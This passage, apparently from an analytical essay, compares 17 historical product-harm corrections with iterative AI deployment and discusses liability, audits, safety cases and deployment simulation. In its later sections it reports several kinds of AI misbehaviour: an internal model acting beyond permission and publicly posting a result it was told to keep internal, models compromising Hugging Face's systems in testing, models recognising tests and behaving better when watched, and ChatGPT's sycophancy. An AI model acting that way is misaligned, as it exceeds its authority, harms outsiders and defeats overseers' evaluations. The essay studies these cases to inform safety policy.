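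| Facebook's angry reaction | 2021, from leaks | Small cut, 2018; weight of zero, 2020 | Less misinformation, by an unpublished amount | Engineering | At least until October 2021 |
| Facebook's election measures | 2016 | 63 temporary changes, 2020 | Untrustworthy sources' share of news views down 24% | Fear of unrest and blame | No |
| British children's default settings | By 2017 | A few from 2017; most in 2021 | Effect on harm unmeasured | Regulation | Settings still in place |
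| Instagram and teenagers | 2017 | Hidden likes, 2019; Teen Accounts, 2024 | No independent figure | Litigation, after press coverage | Too early to tell |
| Tay | March 2016 | Withdrawal after 16 hours | Tay's abuse stopped | Competition | Largely |
| Galactica | November 2022 | Demonstration closed after three days | None | Competition | Later models improved, with setbacks |
| Bing's chatbot | November 2022 | Turn limits, February 2023 | No published rate | Competition | In part |
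| Replika | Early 2023 | Erotic chat removed, February 2023 | None published | Probably regulation | In part |
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Pop-ups the same month; open-ended chat ended for minors in 2025 | None published | Litigation | Too early to tell |
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | April 2025 | New instructions within three days | None published for the update | Engineering, hastened by ridicule | Yes, for that version |
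| ChatGPT in crisis conversations | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | 39% to 52% fewer bad replies in OpenAI's tests | Mainly litigation | Unclear |

Only six of the 17 cases have a published figure for an improvement: cloning, the Note 7, phone theft, YouTube, Facebook's election measures and ChatGPT's crisis replies. In three of them, some or all of the harm later returned. Cloning and the Note 7 are the clearest cases of lasting correction. Hearing-aid interference would probably be a third if anyone had measured how many people still hear a buzz.

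The fastest fixes came when the product was new. Samsung acted within about two weeks of releasing the Note 7, as did Microsoft with Tay and Bing's chatbot (counting from its wider launch), Meta with Galactica, and OpenAI with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A company loses less by withdrawing something that few people depend on yet. OpenAI took far longer to retire GPT-4o itself, which people had grown attached to. How much people depend on a product may explain more of the difference in speed than the type of pressure does. Technical ability explains less, since YouTube and Facebook could also change their software overnight but took years to act.

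Regulation and litigation were usually slower. The British design code took full effect three years after the law that required it, and the states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle. But companies find the results harder to undo. Facebook dropped its election measures within months, while Meta can't drop its new limits for teenagers without defying a court judgment. Voluntary fixes lasted best when the company gained from keeping them, as carriers did with authentication.

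These seventeen cases can only suggest explanations. They are few, and they were included because they became well known. Meta was responsible for four of them and three involved OpenAI's models, so they are not all independent. Several pressures often arrived together, so someone else could reasonably fill in the pressure column differently.

### When the maker bears the cost

A company has an obvious reason to correct a harm that costs it money. Phone cloning fits this explanation best, since large carriers absorbed the losses and paid for authentication, while small carriers with less to lose held back. The Note 7 also fits. Phone theft and phone use while driving fit as well, because people outside the companies bear most of the harm and correction has been slow or absent.

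Hearing aids and British children's settings are weak exceptions. Companies fixed problems that mainly hurt other people, but they did so after lawmakers had made inaction expensive. Facebook's "angry" reaction is a stronger exception, because the company's own staff pushed for the fix without any visible legal threat. YouTube is an exception in the opposite direction, because it was slow to act even after advertisers began a boycott.

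Courts can shift the cost of harm to the maker by awarding damages, but a single award may be too small to matter. *After Liability* (Shahi, Shelby and Monsivais, 2026) compares Meta's $4.2 million share of the K.G.M. verdict with its 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. The same proportion of a $100,000 salary would be about $2. The verdict also did not specify what Meta should redesign.

More than 10,000 individual claims against social media companies were pending in May 2026. If Meta had to pay $4.2 million in each of 10,000 cases, the total would be $42 billion, or about a fifth of a year's revenue. That total is far too high as a forecast, since many claims will fail or concern other companies, but the risk of many such awards helps explain why a company might settle after losing a case it could easily afford.

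*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partner organisations, reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements in technology, public health and civil rights. It concludes that damages alone are unlikely to improve safety much, because companies can absorb the payments and carry on. It recommends combining damages with an independent monitor and orders to change the product, especially its default settings. It also recommends that companies withhold product changes from a random group of users, which would provide the comparison that YouTube never published. Its recommendations leave out staff training and most remedies that depend on users' consent, because these tend to work poorly.

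This review covered past remedies but didn't test them statistically, and one of the partners, Tech Justice Law, represents people who are suing chatbot companies. The 17 cases can't be used to test the conclusion either, because every maker that paid damages also faced pressure to change its product. But the conclusion is plausible for a company as profitable as Meta.

### Why unhappy users stay

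In most markets, competition makes a company bear some of the cost of harming its customers, because unhappy customers leave. This works less well for social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the offers were real, so students had a reason to answer honestly. These are the average answers among users of each app:

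| Who gives up the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while researchers ask others at the university to do the same | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participating student at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On average, Instagram and TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit on their own but would have paid to have everyone quit together. This has been called a product market trap, in which people use something they wish did not exist because staying away while others use it is even worse. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it.

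The size of the trap is uncertain. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid something for a campus-wide shutdown, but only 33% said they preferred a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would have paid and 57% preferred a world without it. The experiment covered only college students, and some of the researchers have founded a company that encourages group breaks from social media. Still, even the lower figures imply that many users would rather the product did not exist, while the company that runs it sees only that they keep using it.

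A rival with a safer app has trouble exploiting this discontent, because it must attract people whose friends are still on the old one. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they left alone. This gives some support to Meta's argument for common rules, because limits on all of Meta's teenage users may send more of them to rival apps than experiments on individuals suggest.

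Competition could even make feeds more harmful, as *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model of a dominant platform and a weaker rival. In the model, both platforms earn more when harmful content keeps people online longer, but only some users consider the harm when choosing a platform.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rival can lead a dominant platform to make its feed more harmful. Suppose 40 out of 100 users consider the harm. Without a rival, the platform can keep all 100 with a mildly harmful feed that each person watches for 1.5 hours a day, or 150 hours in total. A very harmful feed would drive away the careful 40 and hold the other 60 for two hours each, or 120 hours, so the mild feed earns more. When a rival appears, the platform needs a cleaner feed to keep the careful users. If each person watches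 that feed for only an hour, the total is 100 hours, so the platform earns more by showing the very harmful feed and losing the careful users.

If 60 of the 100 users were careful, the very harmful feed would bring in only 80 hours, and competition would lead to the cleaner feed instead. Competition therefore doesn't always backfire in the model. The model isn't evidence about any particular platform, but it gives a reason to doubt that more competition would reduce harm while most users ignore it.

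These findings may also explain why competition worked so much better on early chatbots. People who disliked Galactica could stop using it without losing touch with anyone.

### When people can see the harm

A harm's visibility seems to speed up correction mainly when it threatens the maker's sales or reputation. Makers were fastest to fix harms that people could see and trace to one product, such as burning phones, Tay's tweets, Bing's threats and ChatGPT's flattery. The effects of YouTube and Instagram were harder to isolate, and correction took years. People with hearing aids also waited a long time, even though they could hear the buzz and knew which device caused it. So did victims of phone theft, whose loss was obvious.

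In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, hospitals had set up the scanners wrongly, and the courts cleared the manufacturers of liability. But press coverage made doctors and patients more worried about radiation, and patent applications for radiation safety then more than doubled relative to those for other radiation-imaging technology.

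The manufacturers also revived a slower, long-abandoned method that could cut doses by up to 80% or 90%. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* finds that the coverage also led to more new products. Public attention achieved a great deal here without liability, probably because each hospital could buy a safer scanner regardless of what other hospitals were using.

Press coverage seems to influence social media companies too. Researchers matched 19,560 news articles from 2005 to 2021 about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with 252 changes to the companies' published rules. They used survival analysis, which estimates how quickly an event happens and what makes it more likely. For each additional unit of negative coverage since a platform's last change, the chance of a new change was 6% higher. The link was strongest in the first three months after the last change and had disappeared by about eight months.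 It didn't depend noticeably on how profitable the company was.

This is evidence that companies rewrite their rules when the press criticises them, but not that they reduce harm. The researchers did not examine what the changes were for, and Facebook could alter its ranking weights without rewriting any public rule. In their data, news about regulatory action predicted fewer changes. That seems to conflict with the British experience, but the number of articles about regulation is a poor measure of regulation, and the data ended before the British code took full effect.

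### When the fix costs little

When Facebook stopped giving weight to angry reactions, its users stayed as active as before, and the company kept the change. Zuckerberg would not accept a wider change to reshared posts if it materially reduced interactions. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors affected fewer than 10% of its users. In Britain, large companies made children's accounts private but left personalised feeds on by default. In all these cases, companies more readily accepted fixes that did little harm to their business.

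Two cases don't fit this pattern. Samsung's recall cost billions of dollars, though leaving the phones on sale would probably have cost more. Apple could turn on its driving mode by default, apparently at little expense, but it hasn't, perhaps because it would gain little.

These exceptions suggest comparing what the maker would pay for the fix with what it pays for the harm. Suppose a harm costs society *H* dollars a year, the maker bears a share *s* of that, and a complete fix would cost the maker *F* dollars a year. A maker that cares only about money will fix the harm if *sH* is greater than *F*. For example, if the harm costs $100 million a year, the maker bears 5% of it and the fix costs $20 million a year, the maker saves money by doing nothing, although the fix would leave society $80 million a year better off.

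Laws and lawsuits raise *s*, and bad publicity does too when customers can easily leave. Engineers can lower *F*, as Microsoft's did when they found a way to relax Bing's unpopular turn limits. The formula also helps explain the angry reaction, because when *F* is close to zero, a small benefit to the company or a little conscience among its staff is enough. It doesn't fully explain YouTube's delay after the boycott, unless managers expected to lose more from reduced viewing than from departing advertisers.

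### When outsiders can check

Outside checks don't seem necessary for a first fix. Facebook dealt with the angry reaction in private, and carriers relied on their own estimates of fraud. Outside checks are not sufficient either. Government observers have counted drivers handling their phones since 2005, but phone makers have still not made a driving mode the default.

Checks may matter more for whether a fix is genuine and lasts. Laboratories can test whether a phone interferes with a hearing aid, and the fix for that interference has lasted. Outsiders could not see when most of Facebook's election measures began or ended, so Facebook could easily drop them quietly. Testers found that adults could still message some teenagers on Instagram, and Meta fixed the fault after the testing period. But an auditor without legal power can only report a problem. In 2020, Faddoul and colleagues documented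 the rebound in YouTube's recommendations of conspiracy videos, and an audit the next year found no clear improvement.

Hiding information can also prevent lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers in 100 categories of medical device send some reports of injuries and malfunctions to a database the public could not see. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that more public reports made litigation more likely, but that hidden reports made no difference. Presumably, lawyers could not use the hidden reports to identify patterns of harm.

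An outsider can achieve much more if it can punish as well as check. In July 2022 Google tightened its rules for apps in its Android store, including those on violent threats and the denial of major tragedies. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) studied the effect on three small social networks popular with American conservatives. Gettr was already in the store and Truth Social wanted to join it. Google had expelled Gab in 2017, so the new rules gave Gab no reason to change, and McRae used it as the comparison.

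The study covered more than 28 million posts by 62,000 users. After the policy change, threatening content fell sharply on Gettr and Truth Social compared with Gab. It fell most among users who had posted the most of it. For each standard deviation more threatening a user's earlier posts had been, it fell by an additional 40% to 60% of the average level before the change. The effect lasted until the data ended in December 2024, and McRae found no sign that people moved their threats to Gab.

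Google had shown that it would enforce the rules. In August 2022 it rejected Truth Social's app and reportedly sent the company screenshots of posts that incited violence. It approved the app in October, on the condition that the company remove such posts.

The improvement had a drawback, because users also posted less about election fraud, vaccines and the Capitol attack, and much of that speech was lawful. McRae also measured threats with software that scores text, which can misjudge individual posts. The networks still needed access to the store, so the study can't show whether the effect would last once the pressure ended. The approach might also fail with a larger company. Gettr depended on Google far more than the reverse, but many Android users would object if Google removed Instagram.

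### Does liability lead to safer products?

Lawsuits led to many of the recent changes at Instagram, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Such lawsuits could make later products safer or discourage companies from developing new ones. The best evidence on this comes from medical devices.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40% less likely to seek FDA permission for a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the slowdown did not spread to the defendant's other products. Judging by its patents, the defendant's research did not slow either.

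The devices introduced during and after the litigation also seemed safer, since injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient. But companies filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which also suggests that the newer devices were safer.

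Part of the seven-year wait for a safer generation may come from lawyers advising against a redesign, because it can suggest to a jury that the old product was defective. Some courts, however, refuse to admit evidence of a redesign, as in *Modisette v. Apple*.

Liability can do more damage when it falls on a company that doesn't control the design. Around 1990, hundreds of patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied only the material. Brookings reports that DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Implant patents ended up about 35% below where they would have been had they grown as fast as patents for other medical devices. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) attributes a large fall in implant innovation to the suppliers' increased risk.

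Brookings describes two broader studies that are more favourable to liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally invested more in research, unless those costs were exceptionally high. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy equipment that reduced their mistakes.

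Liability seems to encourage safer products when it falls on the company that designs them and is not ruinous. That describes Meta better than DuPont. Software makers can usually release a new version without a regulator's approval, so lawsuits may delay them less than they delay device makers. The greater danger may be that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for harm, as it reportedly did at YouTube.

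### Fixes that nobody hears about

Defenders of iterative deployment can object, largely correctly, that this comparison leaves out most of its successes, because engineers fix many faults before anyone complains and companies rarely announce these fixes. The public knows about the angry reaction mainly because an employee leaked documents, and Wood heard about major child-safety changes that companies had never publicised. Makers almost certainly correct a larger share of faults than the 17 cases suggest.

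But secrecy also hides failures. The leak that revealed Facebook's fix to the angry reaction also revealed proposals the company had rejected. Silent fixes are probably most common where the fault is cheap to repair or costs the maker money. If so, including them would raise the overall rate of correction but strengthen the pattern in the known cases.

The number of faults fixed is also a poor guide to the amount of harm prevented. Suppose engineers quietly fix 1,000 faults that would each have hurt 100 people, but leave one that hurts a million. They have fixed 99.9% of the faults but prevented only about 9% of the harm.

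A better estimate would require a random sample of faults from companies' internal records, with the number of people each affected. Chapman and colleagues recommend public collections of lawsuit documents, but these would over-represent disputed failures, just as news coverage does. An independent monitor with access to a company's incident logs could draw a fairer sample.

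## What the record implies for releasing AI step by step

The record supports iterative deployment most strongly when a fault shows up quickly, happens on the maker's own servers and embarrasses the maker. The support is much weaker when a harm builds up slowly or falls on people outside the company. Some of the harms that AI developers worry about have no close parallel among the 17 cases.

### The four steps applied to AI

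Public use revealed harms well when a single example, such as a burning phone, was enough to show the problem. Harms that appear only in averages, such as Instagram's effect on teenagers, were much harder to notice. AI will probably cause both kinds. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, someone can publish the transcript, but a slight increase in loneliness across millions of people would not be visible in any one transcript.

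Finding the cause of a harm should be easier for a chatbot than for a phone, because the maker can run two versions side by side. OpenAI quickly traced ChatGPT's flattery to an update but was less certain why the update caused it, since nobody had written the flattery into the model and there was no faulty line of code to find.

Whether the maker fixes a harm will still depend on whom the harm affects. A model that disobeys instructions on OpenAI's own computers threatens OpenAI, much as cloned phones threatened the carriers, whereas a model that people become dependent on may earn it money. Competition can also make a company less willing to act. In its April 2025 safety framework, quoted by AiNews, OpenAI warned that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, but the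 clause still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

The clearest advantage of a hosted model, which runs on the maker's own servers, is that the maker can undo an update within days. OpenAI did this when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But users' attachment to a model can slow the maker down, as it did with GPT-4o.

### What limited use can teach

Defenders of iterative deployment can also argue that nothing fully replaces real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), says that most tests before release reveal little about how often a fault will occur afterwards. The tests cover too few situations, those situations are unrepresentative, and models can generally tell that they are being tested. Developers also can't write a test for a fault that nobody has imagined.

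The best evidence for this argument is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes pursued its task in ways its users had not permitted. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious repeat.

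In this case OpenAI noticed a fault, worked out a response and acted before the public had access to the model. The account comes from OpenAI alone and gives no failure rates, but it describes what a defender of iterative deployment would hope to see. However, the fault had led the model to publicly post a research result that OpenAI had told it to share only internally. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already used the method in their own work. The leak was harmless, though dangerous information could spread in the same way.

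This experience supports limited, monitored release much more than mass release. A developer can watch a small group of users closely and can stop the release without disappointing millions of people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out different safeguards for research, use inside the company and use by the public.

Rare harms will not show up in a small group of users. A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of *n* people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So even if 3,000 users come to no harm in a trial, the rate could be one in 1,000, which would mean a million people harmed among a billion users. Widening access in stages and looking for problems at each stage reduces this risk but does not remove it.

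### What GPT-2 showed

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in stages because it feared that people would misuse it. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Many academics thought the fear was exaggerated, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed this caution to the belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release and accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view the release foreshadowed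 iterative deployment.

The sequence of releases supports Brundage, but he was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought the statement made caution look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. That is some evidence that OpenAI overestimated the risk, but it doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. If a developer delays every model that has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about nine in ten of those delays will look unnecessary afterwards. OpenAI was also going to publish the model's weights, which it could never take back.

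Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small.

### Robinson's objection

The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

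A longer summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more of his reasoning. Robinson argued that a company that improves its safeguards after finding problems in use is bound to fail periodically, and that these failures grow as its models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to borrow safety practices from aviation and nuclear power, and to develop the science needed to make models behave safely when nobody is watching before building much stronger ones. He expected the pressure for this to come from outside the companies.

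OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There was evidence for this. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reported that OpenAI had also just shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

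OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to harm that had already happened. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal tests, OpenAI's models had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also paused to prevent further harm, because early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, when the developer has learned nothing from public use.

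Robinson's comparison with aviation allows for more learning from failure than his slogan suggests. Flying became safe partly because people studied crashes. But independent investigators did much of this work, and regulators could ground aircraft until the maker had fixed a fault. AI developers still mostly investigate their own failures.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics, taking a more cautious position than in its 2025 statement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

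### The comparison with drug trials

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made a related objection in 2023 in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. A drug company can't sell a medicine with known safety problems and promise to deal with them as people use it. It must first test the drug in phases, on volunteers who give informed consent, and show that it is safe and effective. Mizrahi wants technology companies to carry the same burden of proof.

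Drug trials are a kind of staged release, and companies continue to study a drug's effects after it goes on sale. But trials usually have a comparison group and participants who know they are taking part, and an outside body decides whether the drug can go on sale. Iterative deployment often has none of these. A developer could add a comparison group and informed participants by asking for volunteers and giving a random half of them the new model.

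The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers change chatbots every few months, so by the end of a trial lasting several years, few people would still be using the model it tested. Informed consent also protects only the volunteers, not the people a volunteer deceives or attacks with the model's help.

### Six generations without a fix

Slow corrections are a particular problem when models change quickly. Suppose a model causes a harm from launch, the fix takes 24 months, and the company ships a new model every four months. The company will ship six generations with the fault, at months 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, before the fix arrives. In general, if a fix takes *L* months and a new model ships every *T* months, about *L*/*T* generations ship with the fault.

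Both numbers are realistic. YouTube first changed its recommendations of conspiracy videos about two years after the first public evidence of a problem. OpenAI released at least four versions of its main model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, or more than one every four months.

Growth in the number of users adds to the harm. If 100 million people use the first model and the number of users rises by 25% with each new one, the six models expose people to the fault about 11 times as much as the first model alone. Unfixed harms can also accumulate. If every new model introduces one harm that takes 24 months to fix, then after two years the company will always have about six unfixed harms, even though it eventually fixes each of them.

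The calculation matters much less for faults that a company can fix in days, because those faults affect only one generation. A new model may also happen to lack the old fault. But harms that develop slowly are harder to study when models change quickly, because most people will have switched models by the time researchers have measured the effects of the first.

At least one company has begun to slow down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait concerns AI speeding up its own development. For consumer harms, two weeks is long enough to notice a problem like ChatGPT's flattery but far too short to notice an effect like Instagram's on teenagers.

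### Where older products are a poor guide

Each of the 17 cases left society able to try again. Some people died, and no later version could help them, but companies, courts and regulators could still act. The record therefore can't show how people would fare after a mistake that took away their ability to correct it. Even a small risk of such a mistake adds up over many releases. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 30 releases would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is invented, and developers might reduce it by learning from smaller failures, but only if those failures resemble the catastrophe closely enough to show how to avoid it.

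A developer can quickly correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot correct other people's copies once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that deployment has many degrees, from access through the developer's servers to open release of the weights. After an open release, as with the leaked Llama model, nobody can recall every copy. Ordinary users may move to newer and safer models, but people who want to misuse the old one have no reason to switch.

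The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a sudden, large jump in ability between models can make earlier safeguards stop working. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 is a modest example. Earlier models had usually given up when they met an obstacle, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would act.

A phone battery also can't detect that it is being tested. Some older products could, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But Volkswagen's engineers designed that software to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If the model then behaves better during tests than in use, the developer will release it with false confidence.

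### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation partly addresses this last problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's reply and has the new model write one in its place. OpenAI then counts the faults in the new replies. It removes identifying details first, and uses only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

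Models had difficulty distinguishing these simulations from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% in some traditional tests.

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Across this and earlier GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages might have been 15 or about 7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. The method also correctly predicted whether faults would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

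This kind of test would probably have caught ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 if someone had looked for it, because the flattery appeared in everyday conversations. The test is less likely to catch rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot answers two billion messages a day, a fault at that rate occurs 10,000 times a day. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

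Old conversations also can't show how people will use a model's new abilities. Because the method examines a single reply, it can't show what the user does next, or whether someone becomes dependent on the model over several months. It can catch some of the faults that developers now learn about after they harm the public, but mainly those that are common and visible in the text.

Outsiders could use a version of the method to check a company's claims without access to anyone's private conversations. OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The results were less accurate but still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

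### Safety cases

A developer could also have to make a safety case before deploying its model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case for the replacement Galaxy Note 7 phones, meaning a written argument that they were safe, would have exposed Samsung's assumption that no second fault could cause a fire. A reviewer could then have asked for evidence supporting that assumption before customers received the phones.

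In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. The requirement would apply well before public release, when the Hugging Face incident showed that some risks had already begun. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

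That is a serious limitation, since a safety case is only as good as its evidence. A company that writes its own case also has a reason to make it persuasive, and may overlook evidence against it. Even so, an imperfect safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, as Brundage and Mizrahi want, and records the company's assumptions so that others can check them after something goes wrong.

### Incident reports and audits

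American states have begun to require more openness. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

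Incident reports should help people notice harms and learn from other companies' failures. Their value will depend partly on who can read them, since the medical device reports that the FDA kept from the public did not make lawsuits more likely. New York's fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers. Bad publicity may be a bigger incentive than the fine.

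Audits could show whether a company's safeguards exist and work, which outsiders could rarely establish in the earlier cases. But a company that ships a model every four months will release three between annual audits. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they may approve a weak one.

These laws also focus on the most extreme dangers. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would not normally qualify, however many people it affected. Correcting it will still depend mostly on lawsuits and on narrower laws, such as California's rules for companion chatbots.

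Coverage is also more limited for models that only a company's own staff can use. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has released externally, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The behaviour that led to the July pause might fall within that exception, but other risks from internal models might not.

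In October, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen public bodies so they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such a body would address part of Robinson's objection, especially if it could delay a release, much as Google could refuse Truth Social's app.
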